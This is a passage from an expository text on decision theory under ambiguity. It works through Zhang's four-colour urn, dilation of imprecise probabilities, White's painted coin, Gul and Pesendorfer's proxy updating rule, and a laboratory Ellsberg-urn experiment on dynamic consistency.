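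Nehring would drop a different assumption, that the bettor can rank every pair of bets. In his starting point, which he takes from Truman Bewley and Peter Walley, one bet is better than another only if every reasonable prior agrees. If two bets differ only inside an event, each prior ranks them the same way before and after the news that the event occurred, so any unanimous ranking still holds. In the three-colour urn, the priors disagree about red and blue because there may be more or fewer than 30 blue balls. They disagree both when yellow pays 100 dollars and when it pays nothing, and they still disagree after the news "not yellow", so the bettor has no preference that the news could reverse.

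The bettor still has to choose, and Nehring proposes choosing what he calls the robust option. His example is a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. A secular life is worth $-10$ if any god exists and 0 if none does. A religious life is worth 9 if its god exists, $-11$ if a different one does and $-1$ if none does. Choosing a particular faith over the secular life makes sense only if you give its god a probability of at least 5 percent. With more than 20 equally supported faiths, nobody can give every god that much probability, and there is no reason to favour any one of them, so Nehring's believer concludes that the secular life is the sounder choice.

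That argument relies on the other faiths being available. If a government banned all but one, the argument would no longer apply, although the evidence for the remaining god would be the same. Nehring accepts this and argues that robust choice legitimately depends on the set of options, against the usual view that a rational person's choice between two things shouldn't change when a third is removed. Similarly, adding the hedge to the options changed which urns Hanany and Klibanoff's bettor could keep, even though the bettor never chose the hedge.

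## The four-colour urn

In the three-colour urn, every plan held up after the question "Is it red?" was answered, and a yes had the same chance in all the possible urns. Lim's policy example showed that a known chance is not enough in general for every plan to hold up. An urn devised by the economist Jiankang Zhang shows the same with coloured balls. The news has a probability of exactly one half, and the updating rules all give the same beliefs afterwards, but a plan still fails.

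### Two facts about 100 balls

The urn holds 100 balls, each of them black, red, grey or white. The bettor knows that there are 50 black and red balls in total, and also 50 black and grey balls in total. If $b$ balls are black, then $50-b$ are red and $50-b$ are grey, which leaves

$$100-b-(50-b)-(50-b)=b$$

white ones. There are always as many white balls as black ones, and as many grey as red. The number $b$ can be anything from 0 to 50, so there are 51 possible urns.

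Four colours make 16 events. Apart from the impossible event and the certain one, they are:

| Events | Balls | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or red; grey or white; black or grey; red or white | 50 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any single colour | 0 to 50 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Black or white; red or grey | 0 to 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Any three colours | 50 to 100 | 1/2 | 1 |

"Black or red" and "black or grey" each have a probability of 1/2 in every urn. They overlap in black, whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Normally the probability of an overlap follows from the other three terms in

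$$P(\text{black})=P(\text{black or red})+P(\text{black or grey})-P(\text{not white}).$$

Here that gives $\tfrac12+\tfrac12-(1-P(\text{white}))$, which is just $P(\text{white})$, and the bettor doesn't know that either.

Epstein and Zhang explain why the events with known probabilities should form a family of this shape. Someone who can assign a probability to an event can subtract it from 1 to get the probability of the event's complement. Someone who can assign probabilities to two events that don't overlap can add them to get the probability of their union. But the probabilities of two events don't generally determine the probability of their intersection. A family that contains the certain event and is closed under complements and under unions of non-overlapping events is a $\lambda$-system, also known as a Dynkin system. With infinitely many events, the unions may be countable. The six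 events of known probability in Zhang's urn form a $\lambda$-system.

Probability theory normally starts from an algebra, a family of events that is also closed under intersections. The smallest algebra containing both "black or red" and "black or grey" has all 16 events in this urn, including ten to which the bettor can't give a probability. But an algebra made only of events with known probabilities has to leave out one of the two facts about the urn. Savage's derivation of probabilities from choices also relies on intersections, so Epstein and Zhang had to use a different theorem, which Zhang had proved for $\lambda$-systems.

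Intersections also allow a few probabilities to determine the rest. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) gives Dynkin's theorem, by which a $\lambda$-system containing a collection closed under intersections also contains every event built from that collection. The events on which two distributions agree form a $\lambda$-system, so distributions that agree on a collection closed under intersections agree on everything built from it. The 51 priors agree on "black or red" and "black or grey" but not on their intersection, "black", so they can disagree about ten events. Telling the bettor how many balls are black would fix the probabilities of all ten.

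The overlap causes trouble for capacities as well. Convexity would require the lower probabilities of "not white" and "black" to add up to at least as much as those of "black or red" and "black or grey". They add up to 1/2, and the other two add up to 1. So this capacity isn't convex, and the Choquet and maxmin values of a bet can differ. Take one ticket that pays 50 dollars on black or red and another that pays 50 dollars on black or grey. Each is worth 25 dollars by either method. Together they pay 100 dollars on black, 50 on red or grey and nothing on white, which has an expected payoff of 50 dollars in every one of the 51 urns, and a maxmin bettor values the pair at 50. A Choquet bettor who uses the lower probabilities values it at

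$$50\cdot\nu(\text{not white})+50\cdot\nu(\text{black})=25+0$$

dollars, as if the second ticket were worthless.

### News that the ball is black or red

The bettor asks whether the drawn ball is either black or red, and learns that it is. This answer had probability 1/2 for every urn, so a bettor who had put equal weights on the 51 urns keeps them equal, and no likelihood threshold, however strict, rules out any urn. Bayes' rule changes the probability of black from $b/100$ to $b/50$, which ranges from 0 to 1 across the urns.

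The updating rules all give black a lower probability of 0. They always agree when every prior gives the news the same probability. A variant from Kopylov (2003), *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains*, is a better test because black's lower probability isn't zero. With its colours renamed to match this urn, 60 of the 100 balls are black or red, and 60 are black or grey. If $b$ balls are black, then $b-20$ are white, so $b$ is at least 20. After learning "black or red", the probability of black is $b/60$, which is at least 1/3. Maximum likelihood keeps all 41 possible urns because they tie, so it gives the same minimum, and the ratio rule gives $\tfrac15\div\tfrac35=\tfrac13$.

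Dominiak and Lefort use Zhang's original urn to test plans. Once the ball is known to be black or red, the bettor must choose between two bets. The "red bet" pays 100 dollars on red and 1 dollar on black. The "black bet" pays 100 dollars on black and nothing on red. What the bettor receives if the ball is grey or white doesn't depend on the choice, but it varies between three versions of the game:

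| Payoff if the ball is grey or white | Red bet, value before the news | Black bet, value before the news |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on either | 0.50 dollars | 0 |
| 100 dollars on grey, nothing on white | 0.50 dollars | 50 dollars |
| 100 dollars on either | 50.50 dollars | 50 dollars |

These are maxmin values, and the Choquet values are the same. In the middle row, for example, the red bet's expected payoff is $100-1.99b$ dollars, which is lowest at $b=50$. The black bet pays 100 dollars on black or grey, and there are always 50 such balls. So the bettor plans to take the red bet in the first and last versions and the black bet in the middle one. The single dollar on black breaks what would otherwise be ties.

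After the news, the bettor faces the same choice in all three versions. The red bet is worth 1 dollar, because all 50 remaining balls may be black, and the black bet is worth nothing, because they may all be red. A bettor who follows consequentialism therefore takes the red bet every time. This matches the original plan in two versions but not in the middle one, where the bettor replaces a plan worth 50 dollars with one worth 50 cents. The bettor would pay up to 49.50 dollars to be committed to the black bet before asking the question.

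The plan depended on grey balls. In the middle version, an urn with few black balls is bad for the black bet, but it has correspondingly many grey ones, and grey also wins. The two risks cancel exactly:

$$\frac{100\,b}{100}+\frac{100\,(50-b)}{100}=50.$$

Learning that the ball is black or red rules out grey, so a bet on "black or grey" now depends on how many balls are black. The probability of "black or grey" was exactly 1/2, and now it could be anything from 0 to 1. Learning that the ball is grey or white would have had the same effect, which makes this a case of dilation.

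Suppose instead that the bettor knows only that 50 of the balls are black or red, and not how many are grey. "Black or red" still has a probability of 1/2 in every possible urn. But the number of grey balls can now be anything from 0 to 50 whatever $b$ is, so an urn with neither black nor grey balls is possible, and the black bet in the middle version is worth nothing before the news. The bettor plans to take the red bet and does. The set of priors for this urn is rectangular, since any split between black and red can go with any split between grey and white. In Zhang's urn, an extra fact links the two splits, so the first determines the second. That fact makes the black bet worth 50 dollars and also makes the plan fail.

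A bettor who kept the plan, as Hanany and Klibanoff recommend, would have to drop some urns. If the bettor can also toss a coin to choose between the bets, the black bet remains best only if they drop every urn with 25 or fewer black balls. In the three-colour urn, one could argue that "not yellow" was evidence for some urns over others, but here the answer was equally likely in all of them.

Dominiak and Lefort show that updating rules that assign a payoff to the excluded colours match the other rules if every excluded colour gets the same payoff. The rules can disagree when the payoffs differ. In Zhang's urn, a bettor who assigns 100 dollars to grey and nothing to white faces the middle version of the game again and takes the black bet.

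### Zhang's definition

The three versions of the game suggest a way to define an unambiguous event through a bettor's choices. Suppose two bets both pay the same fixed amount $x$ everywhere outside an event $E$. In Zhang's sense, $E$ is unambiguous if changing $x$ never changes which of two such bets is better, and if the same holds with $E$ and its complement exchanged. "Black or red" meets this definition. Moving from the first version to the last raises the payoff on both grey and white from 0 to 100 dollars, and the red bet is better in both versions. The middle version is not a counterexample, because grey and white pay different amounts there. It is a counterexample under the full sure-thing principle, which allows any payoffs outside $E$, so "black or red" is ambiguous in Nehring's sense.

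For a Choquet bettor, according to Dominiak and Lefort, Zhang's definition amounts to a condition on the capacity. For every event $B$ that lies outside $E$,

$$\nu(E\cup B)=\nu(E)+\nu(B),$$

and the same must hold for the complement of $E$. Nehring's condition covers events that lie partly inside $E$ and partly outside. "Black or grey" is one of these. It has a lower probability of 1/2, while its two parts have lower probabilities of 0.

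If $\nu$ is the lower probability from a set of priors, an event satisfies Zhang's condition on the capacity exactly when it is unambiguous in the basic sense. If every prior gives $E$ the probability $c$, then for any event $B$ disjoint from $E$, each prior's probability for $E\cup B$ is $c$ more than its probability for $B$, so $\nu(E\cup B)=\nu(B)+c$. Conversely, applying the condition with $B=E^c$ gives $\nu(E)+\nu(E^c)=1$, which is possible only if all the priors agree on $E$.

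The definition in terms of choices is slightly broader than the condition on the capacity, as the blue-or-green urn shows. No plan fails there, so the event "blue or green" satisfies Zhang's definition, and even the full sure-thing principle, although its probability isn't known. The equivalence between Nehring's condition and the sure-thing principle therefore has the same exception as Dominiak and Lefort's theorem about plans.

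The events that pass Zhang's test need not form a $\lambda$-system. Kopylov shows that, without further assumptions, they are guaranteed to form only a weaker structure called a mosaic. In a mosaic, the union of two non-overlapping members has to be a member only if the remaining cases can also be divided into members. The difference can arise for Choquet bettors, although Dominiak suggests that it doesn't. Take five balls numbered 1 to 5, and a capacity that gives every event its share of the balls, except that it gives "1, 3 or 5" a value of 1/2 instead of 3/5. Then "1 or 2" and "3 or 4" both satisfy Zhang's condition. Their union doesn't, because its complement is ball 5, and combining ball 5 with "1 or 3" gives a value of 1/2 instead of $\tfrac15+\tfrac25$. No set of priors produces this capacity, since priors that agree on two non-overlapping events also agree on their union.

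In Zhang's *Subjective ambiguity, expected utility and Choquet expected utility* (2002), the bettor judges ambiguous bets by approximating them with unambiguous ones. The capacity is an inner measure, so each event gets the probability of the most probable unambiguous event it contains. In the original urn this reproduces the lower probabilities. "Not white" gets 1/2 because it contains "black or red", and black gets 0 because the only event of known probability inside it is the impossible one. In Kopylov's variant, black again gets 0, although at least 20 of the 100 balls must be black. The bettor overlooks what the two facts imply together and, after learning that the ball is black or red, still gives black 0, where the lower probability is 1/3.

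Another objection, from Epstein and Zhang, is that some people fail the test for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Suppose the bettor knows that there are 25 balls of each colour, but gives a chance $p$ of getting at least a certain amount the weight $p^2$. Compare a bet that pays 100 dollars on red with one that pays 30 dollars on black or red. If grey and white pay nothing, the bets are worth $100/16=6.25$ dollars and $30/4=7.50$, so the second is better. If grey and white pay 100 dollars, they are worth $100\cdot\tfrac9{16}=56.25$ dollars and $30+70\cdot\tfrac14=47.50$, so the first is better. "Black or red" therefore fails Zhang's test although the bettor knows every probability. People depart from expected payoffs in roughly this way, most famously in the Allais paradox, and Epstein and Zhang's more general definition is meant to leave such cases out.

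### The consistency that remains

Bettors can still rely on some plans after news that is unambiguous in Zhang's sense. In the four-colour urn, let $V$ be the value of a bet after the answer "black or red". If grey and white both pay $x$, the bet's value before the news is

$$\tfrac12V+\tfrac12x,$$

so whichever of two such bets is better beforehand is better afterwards. The order can change only when the payoffs on grey and white differ.

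Dominiak and Lefort's second theorem concerns two weakened forms of dynamic consistency. One is Pires's condition on bets that are exactly as good as a sure amount after the news. The other is dynamic consistency for bets whose payoff depends only on the news, such as one that pays 30 dollars if the ball is black or red and 10 dollars if it is grey or white. Dominiak and Lefort prove that a Choquet bettor satisfies both if and only if the pieces of news, and all events made by combining them, are unambiguous in Zhang's sense and the bettor updates by the ratio rule.

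The theorem assumes at least three possible pieces of news. With only two, the requirement about constant bets always holds, and the theorem could fail. For example, if the news answers "Is it yellow?" in the three-colour urn, two bets that are constant on "black or red" and equally good after it must pay the same amount there. A bettor who updates prior by prior therefore meets this requirement, and also meets Pires's condition after any news, yet yellow is ambiguous in every sense.

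Suppose instead that a bettor on the three-colour urn will be told the exact colour, so there are three possible pieces of news. The requirement about constant bets now also applies to combinations such as "not yellow". After learning "not yellow", a prior-by-prior updater is indifferent between 100 dollars on red and 33.33 dollars on red or blue. Before the news, if both bets pay nothing on yellow, the first is worth 33.33 dollars and the second only 11.11, because there may be 60 yellow balls. The requirement therefore fails, as the theorem implies.

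## Two-stage draws: when every signal makes a known probability vague

A fair coin and a two-colour urn are enough to recreate Zhang's urn. Someone tosses the coin and then draws a ball from an urn of 50, of which $b$ are blue and the rest green. The bettor doesn't know $b$, but knows that the toss has no effect on the draw. The four possible results have the same probabilities as Zhang's four colours:

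| Result | Probability | Colour in Zhang's urn |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and blue | $b/100$ | Black |
| Heads and green | $(50-b)/100$ | Red |
| Tails and green | $(50-b)/100$ | Grey |
| Tails and blue | $b/100$ | White |

"Black or red" corresponds to heads, and "black or grey" corresponds to a match, meaning heads with blue or tails with green. Both have probability 1/2 in all 51 possible urns.

Suppose the bettor sees neither the coin nor the ball, but learns whether they match. Then

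$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{match})=\frac{b/100}{1/2}=\frac{b}{50},\qquad P(\text{heads}\mid\text{no match})=\frac{50-b}{50}.$$

After either answer, the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Under the maxmin rule, a 100-dollar bet on heads was worth 50 dollars before the answer and is worth nothing after it. The updating rules all agree, because every prior gives a match the same probability.

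In any one urn, the two probabilities average 1/2, so if one answer lowers the probability of heads, the other raises it. The maxmin bettor treats both answers as lowering it because she judges each with a different urn. The worst urn has no blue balls after a match and 50 after a mismatch.

### When dilation occurs

Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, say that a question dilates an event $A$ if every possible answer $E$ widens the range of its probability at both ends:

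$$\underline{P}(A\mid E)<\underline{P}(A)\le\overline{P}(A)<\overline{P}(A\mid E).$$

The lower and upper bars mark the smallest and largest probabilities in the set of priors. By this definition, the guard's answer dilates prisoner A's chance of living, and the coin-tossing announcer dilates the probability of red in the three-colour urn. The direct question "Is it yellow?" does not dilate the probability of red, because the answer "yellow" rules out red.

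Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. Under a given prior, $A$ and an answer are positively correlated if learning the answer raises the probability of $A$, negatively correlated if it lowers it, and independent if it makes no difference. Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that if a question dilates $A$, then for each answer $E$, every prior that minimises $P(A\mid E)$ makes $A$ and $E$ negatively correlated, and every prior that maximises it makes them positively correlated. If the set of priors is also closed and convex, it contains, for each answer, a prior under which $A$ and the answer are independent.

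They also gave a condition that guarantees dilation. For each answer $E$, at least one of the priors that initially give $A$ its lowest probability must make $A$ and $E$ negatively correlated, and at least one of those that initially give $A$ its highest probability must make them positively correlated. The proof is that if $P(A)$ is already the lowest in the set and $P(A\mid E)$ is lower still, learning $E$ lowers the bottom of the range. The same reasoning shows that the top rises.

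If $A$ has a known probability, a question dilates $A$ exactly when, for every answer, some prior in the set makes the answer evidence for $A$ and another makes it evidence against $A$. In the coin problem, a match is evidence for heads if the urn has more than 25 blue balls and evidence against heads if it has fewer. The reverse holds for a mismatch. Heads and a match are independent only if the urn has exactly 25 blue balls.

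Pedersen and Wheeler use this to answer critics who describe dilation as one event mysteriously affecting an unrelated one. If the bettor knows that two events are independent, meaning independent under every prior, learning about one can't dilate the probability of the other. Seeing only the ball, for instance, leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. They illustrate dilation with an example from the statistician Peter Walley, in which a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 on each of two tosses, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. Learning the second result dilates the probability of heads on the first. The probability of two heads can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, so the example has the same structure as Zhang's urn.

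Pedersen and Wheeler also propose a condition that is meant to be necessary and sufficient for dilation in any closed and convex set of priors. For each answer $E$, all priors that come close enough to minimising $P(A\mid E)$ must make $A$ and $E$ negatively correlated, and all that come close enough to maximising it must make them positively correlated. The condition works when the probability of $A$ is known, but it fails in general. Suppose an urn holds ten large balls and ten small ones. Either four of the large and six of the small balls are red, or five of the large and one of the small, and the set of priors also contains every weighted average of these two. The probability of red is then between 0.3 and 0.5. The condition holds for both sizes, yet learning that the ball is large narrows the range to between 0.4 and 0.5. This happens because the condition depends on how each prior's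 own probability of red changes, whereas dilation depends on how the ends of the whole range change.

### White's painted coin

Philosophers mostly know the problem in a version that Roger White published in 2010, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. A bettor knows nothing about whether a statement X is true. Someone who does know writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. They paint over the heads and tails designs so that the bettor can't tell which side is heads, then toss the coin. It lands with "X" facing up.

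X being true corresponds to drawing a blue ball. The coin shows "X" if it lands heads and X is true, or if it lands tails and X is false, so seeing "X" counts as a match. If the bettor gives X a probability of $x$, the probability of heads after seeing "X" is $x$. A bettor who allows every $x$ from 0 to 1 goes from a probability of exactly 1/2 for heads to complete vagueness, and would have done the same if the coin had shown "not X".

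White had two objections. First, a person who knows nothing about X surely learns nothing about the coin from seeing "X" on it. Second, dilation conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says roughly that your present opinion should agree with the opinion you expect to hold later. The bettor knows in advance that the probability of heads will spread to the whole range from 0 to 1, so by Reflection it should cover that range already, which is absurd for a fair coin. White concluded that imprecise probabilities are at fault. Pedersen and Wheeler list White among those who would use Laplace's principle of indifference instead. The principle gives X a probability of 1/2, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2 whichever side comes up.

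James Joyce, who defends imprecise probabilities, describes a set of priors as a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. A member who gives X a probability of 0.9 should treat seeing "X" face up as strong evidence of heads, and one who gives X 0.1 should treat it as strong evidence of tails. Only a member who gives X exactly 1/2 can ignore what they see. On this view the evidence is relevant, but the bettor doesn't know whether it favours heads or tails. The members all agreed about heads beforehand and disagree afterwards, though none has reasoned badly.

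Joyce and others reply to the Reflection argument that the two later states of opinion are different even though they give heads the same range of probabilities. After "X", the coin is heads exactly when X is true, and after "not X", it is heads exactly when X is false. A bettor who then learned that X was true would be certain of heads in the first case and of tails in the second. Each committee member also satisfies Reflection, since $x$ and $1-x$ are equally likely to be that member's later probability of heads, and they average 1/2.

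That seems a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help a maxmin bettor. The value of a bet on heads depends only on the lowest probability of heads, which falls to 0 in both cases. Given a choice between a 100-dollar ticket on heads and 40 dollars in cash, such a bettor would again pay to choose before hearing the answer. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result, published by I. J. Good in 1967, that free information is worth having before a decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele have argued that part of the result survives for imprecise probabilities.

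Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available. A bettor who follows his rule keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 but no longer conditions on everything they know. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum suspect that dilation's strangeness comes from learning an "if and only if" statement, which they find unintuitive even with precise probabilities. That may explain White's coin, but dilation can also follow from simply seeing a red ball.

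### Two urns of twelve balls

In an example from Gul and Pesendorfer, a fair draw picks urn I or urn II, and a ball is then drawn from that urn. Each urn has 12 balls, each red or green. Urn I has at least 4 red and 2 green, and urn II has at least 4 green and 2 red. The bettor sees the colour of the ball and holds a bet that pays 100 dollars if the ball came from urn I.

If urn I has $r_1$ red balls and urn II has $r_2$, then

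$$P(\text{I}\mid\text{red})=\frac{r_1}{r_1+r_2},\qquad P(\text{I}\mid\text{green})=\frac{12-r_1}{24-r_1-r_2}.$$

Here $r_1$ runs from 4 to 10 and $r_2$ from 2 to 8. After a red ball, the probability of urn I is lowest, at 1/3, when $r_1=4$ and $r_2=8$, and highest, at 5/6, when $r_1=10$ and $r_2=2$. After a green ball, the first case gives the highest probability, 2/3, and the second gives the lowest, 1/6. A bettor who updates prior by prior values the bet at 50 dollars before the draw, 33.33 dollars after red and 16.67 dollars after green, so either color lowers its value.

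Under maximum likelihood updating, the probability of urn I stays precise after either signal. A red ball is most probable when both urns have as many red balls as they can, 10 in urn I and 8 in urn II, which gives urn I a probability of 5/9. A green ball gives 4/9. Red therefore raises the probability of urn I and green lowers it, as with an ordinary prior.

Gul and Pesendorfer's second example is aimed at that rule, which they use in its Dempster–Shafer form. Urn K has 2 red and 2 green balls. Urn U has 4 balls, with at least one of each colour. Again an even draw selects the urn, and the bettor sees the ball and holds a bet on K. A bettor who sees red concludes that U has 3 red balls, and the probability of K is

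$$\frac{2}{2+3}=\frac25.$$

A bettor who sees green concludes that U has 3 green balls, which gives 2/5 again. So the bet's value falls from 50 dollars to 40 either way, and a bookmaker could profit from this bettor just as from the prisoner who updates by maximum likelihood.

The ratio rule has the opposite fault. The lower probability of "K and red" is 2/8 and that of red is 3/8, so the rule raises the probability of K from 1/2 to 2/3 after red, and does the same after green. For a bettor who follows it, the value of a bet on U therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3 whichever colour is drawn.

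### The proxy rule

Gul and Pesendorfer require that not all news be bad news. If a bet would be worth at most $c$ after every possible answer, it must be worth at most $c$ beforehand. Their proxy rule, applied earlier to "Is it yellow?", satisfies this condition. In its general form, the rule has three steps.

The bettor first writes the capacity as lumps of probability, each covering one or more cases. The lower probability of an event is the sum of the lumps that lie wholly inside it. In the first example, each ball in urn I has probability 1/24. The balls known to be red make up a lump of 4/24 on "I and red", those known to be green make up a lump of 2/24 on "I and green", and the other six make up a lump of 6/24 on the two cases together. Urn II has lumps of the same sizes, with the colours reversed.

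Next, the bettor divides every lump that covers cases from two or more answers, giving each answer a share proportional to the number of the lump's cases that belong to it. The lump of 6/24 covers one red case and one green case, so each gets 3/24. The bettor now has a proxy urn I with 7 red and 5 green balls, and a proxy urn II with 5 red and 7 green. No lump is shared between answers any more, so each answer has a definite probability, here 1/2.

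In the last step the bettor applies Bayes' rule to the proxy. Urn I gets 7/12 after a red ball and 5/12 after a green one. In the second example, the proxy for urn U has two balls of each colour, and K stays at 1/2. The table gives the lower probability of the urn the bettor has backed, which was 1/2 before the ball appeared:

| Rule | Urn I, after red | Urn I, after green | Urn K, after either colour |
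|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/5 |
| Maximum likelihood | 5/9 | 4/9 | 2/5 |
| Ratio | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Proxy | 7/12 | 5/12 | 1/2 |

When the news rules out some but not all of the outcomes in a lump, maximum likelihood updating keeps all of the lump's probability and the ratio rule discards it, as in the three-colour urn. The proxy rule keeps a share, so it gave red and blue 1/2 each after "not yellow".

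Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the proxy rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions:

1. If the bettor knows only that the case lies in some set, then after the news they know only that it lies in the part of that set the news allows.
2. If a capacity is a weighted average of two others, then after the news it is a weighted average of what those two become, possibly with new weights.
3. Relabelling the cases makes no difference.
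4. Not all news can be bad news.

In the second example, the bettor's capacity is an even average of two others, one giving urn K probability 1 and the other giving urn U probability 1. Seeing a ball changes neither of these probabilities, so by the second condition K has an exact probability $k$ after a red ball. Red and green play symmetrical roles, so by the third condition $k$ is the same after a green ball. It must be 1/2, because if it were lower, either colour would make a bet on K worse, and if it were higher, either colour would make a bet on U worse.

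Prior-by-prior updating fails the second condition in Gul and Pesendorfer's own first example, although they say it satisfies that condition and present the fourth as what separates their rule from its rivals. By the same reasoning, urn I should have an exact probability after a red ball, but prior-by-prior updating gives it a range from 1/3 to 5/6. The second condition therefore rules out dilation in these examples without any appeal to bad news. Someone who thinks that a red ball leaves the bettor unsure about the urn has no reason to accept that condition, and Gul and Pesendorfer themselves find it hard to interpret as a condition on behaviour.

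Their 2018 paper also describes the proxy rule as a restricted form of prior-by-prior updating, in which the bettor keeps only the priors that give each answer its proxy probability. That description is correct for "Is it yellow?", where the only such urn has 30 blue balls. But in the first example the bettor would keep every prior that gives red a probability of 1/2. One of these has 4 red balls in urn I and 8 in urn II, which lowers the bet's value back to 33.33 dollars. To get the proxy rule's answer, the bettor has to split the unknown balls evenly within each urn, not just in total.

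The proxy rule handles long runs of evidence well. In another of Gul and Pesendorfer's examples, put in terms of urns, one urn is one-third red and the other two-thirds red, and the bettor knows the probability that the first was picked. The bettor sees a long series of draws with replacement, but allows a small probability that some unknown process produced the series. Under the proxy rule, the bettor's probability for the first urn approaches one if fewer than about 42 percent of the balls are red and zero if more than about 58 percent are. In between, it returns to its starting value. This is sensible because 450 red balls in 1,000 would be a very strange result from either urn, so something has probably gone wrong with the draws. Under prior-by-prior updating, a bet on the first urn ends up worth nothing whatever colors are drawn, since the bettor can always suppose that someone rigged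 the series to look that way. Under maximum likelihood updating, the bettor never learns anything about which urn it was.

Tang (2020), in *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, prevents dilation in a different way, prompted partly by experiments in which ambiguity-averse people did not mark down such bets. The bettor uses Bayes' rule, but replaces the probability of the news in each case with the highest probability it could have had in that case. With the coin and the 50-ball urn, a match could have been certain if the coin landed heads, because all the balls might be blue, and also if it landed tails, because all might be green. The two cases therefore count equally, and heads stays at 1/2. No urn could be both all blue and all green, and Tang shows that the resulting probabilities may not come from any prior in the set. In Gul and Pesendorfer's two examples, the rule gives the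 same numbers as maximum likelihood updating. Urn K therefore falls to 2/5 after either colour, and Tang acknowledges that the rule does not satisfy "not all news is bad news".

### What the proxy rule costs

By dividing a lump according to the number of cases it covers, the proxy rule makes the answer depend on how the bettor lists the cases. Suppose the blue balls in the three-colour urn come in light and dark shades, again in unknown proportions. The lump of 2/3 now covers three cases, two of which survive the news "not yellow", so 4/9 stays and red gets

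$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+4/9}=\frac37$$

instead of 1/2. The shades have nothing to do with the question or with a bet on red. Gul and Pesendorfer note that dropping the third condition allows rules with unequal shares, but then the bettor has to decide what the shares should be. Laplace's principle of indifference has the same weakness, and the proxy rule in effect applies that principle to the news.

The proxy rule also does not apply to the coin and the urn as this section first described them, because it requires every lump to be positive and the lower probabilities of the four-colour urn would need lumps of $-1/2$ on each set of three colours. Gul and Pesendorfer's bettor has to start from a different capacity, with a lump of 1/2 on the two heads results and another on the two tails results. When the bettor learns whether there is a match, the rule divides both lumps evenly, and heads stays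 at 1/2. But this capacity omits the fact that the ball comes from the same urn whichever way the coin lands, so it gives a match a lower probability of 0, although the description of the urn implies exactly 1/2. The bettor therefore avoids dilation in part by ignoring the fact that made the probability of a match known.

With that capacity, the value of a bet also depends on whether the bettor sees the coin or the ball first. Take a bet that pays 100 dollars if the two match. If the bettor sees the coin first, the lump for that side stays whole, leaving a bet on one colour from an unknown urn, which is worth nothing. If the bettor sees the ball first, the rule divides both lumps evenly, leaving a bet on a fair coin, which is worth 50 dollars. Working backwards, the bettor values the original bet at nothing in the first case and 50 dollars in the second, though they make no decision between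 the two observations.

Gul and Pesendorfer designed the theory to produce this difference. They assume that a coin hedges against an unknown urn if it settles after the ball, but not if it settles before. If a coin that settled first also hedged, a bettor could remove all ambiguity by tossing a coin to decide which colour to back, as Howard Raiffa argued against Ellsberg in 1961. They acknowledge that some theorists disagree, but *Evaluating ambiguous random variables from Choquet to maxmin expected utility* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2021) still describes the people in their theory as "sensitive to the timing of resolution of uncertainty". Most theories assume without comment that the coin settles second, including the one in which a blend of bets on blue and yellow was worth 33.33 dollars. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) rebuilt Choquet expected utility with the coin first and found that ambiguity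 aversion becomes stronger than in the standard version.

The fourth condition also allows every possible signal to raise the value of a bet. A bettor who expects to see the coin and the ball together values the bet on a match at nothing, and would sell the ticket for 5 dollars. If the ball is then unexpectedly shown first, the bettor values the bet at 50 dollars whichever colour it is, and would buy the ticket back for 45, losing 40 dollars. A bettor who knows the order in advance avoids this loss by working backwards from the last stage when first valuing the bet.

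The order can even make the bettor seem to doubt something they know. If the bettor will hear whether the ball is yellow before seeing it, the proxy rule gives every bet on the three-colour urn the value it would have for a maxmin bettor who believed that red and blue were equally common and that yellow made up anything from none to two thirds of the balls. Those beliefs allow for 45 red balls or only 15, although the bettor knows that there are 30. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that bettors who follow the proxy rule always behave like maxmin bettors with some set of priors, and that with suitable signals the rule can approximate any maxmin bettor as closely as one likes. An observer who sees only a maxmin bettor's choices therefore can't tell whether the set of priors describes what the bettor thinks the urn contains or the order in which they imagine finding out.

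## What people do when told part of the answer

Economists have tested several of these urns in the laboratory, mostly with students betting small sums. A large minority of participants behave as if ambiguity did not matter. Most of those who dislike ambiguity abandon their plans after learning part of the answer, as consequentialism requires when it conflicts with the plan. But they don't value a bet less when a signal makes its known probability ambiguous, although all three updating rules predict that they would.

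### The three-colour urn with a question in the middle

*A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment* (Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort, 2012) reports the central experiment, which Dominiak's thesis describes in detail. Ninety people, all but one of them students, took part in Mannheim in December 2008. They earned an average of 14 euros for about an hour, including money from a short test of statistics and reasoning. The urn was a bucket of table-tennis balls with coloured stickers. The experimenters showed everyone one ball of each colour beforehand, so nobody could think a colour was missing.

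Each person made four choices between bets, and every winning bet paid 4 euros. Two of the choices were Ellsberg's originals. The other two repeated them with the added condition "if you come to know that the ball drawn is not green". Green here corresponds to yellow in the urn with 30 red balls, and the colour names below follow that urn. Participants rated how strongly they preferred each bet, from 0 to 5. The analysis leaves out six people who gave a rating of 0, because they may have been indifferent.

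Of the remaining 84 people, 46 were ambiguity-averse in Ellsberg's original bets, 32 were neutral and 6 preferred ambiguity. The table shows which principles their later choices satisfied. A dash marks a combination that the design makes impossible.

| Principles kept | Averse | Neutral | Ambiguity-loving | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | – | 21 | – | 21 |
| Consequentialism only | 35 | 3 | 6 | 44 |
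| Dynamic consistency only | 6 | – | 0 | 6 |
| Neither | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 |

After the news, 77 percent of people made choices consistent with consequentialism and 32 percent made choices consistent with dynamic consistency. Random choices would have satisfied consequentialism half the time and dynamic consistency a quarter of the time. Among people who were not neutral toward ambiguity, only 12 percent satisfied dynamic consistency, significantly less than chance.

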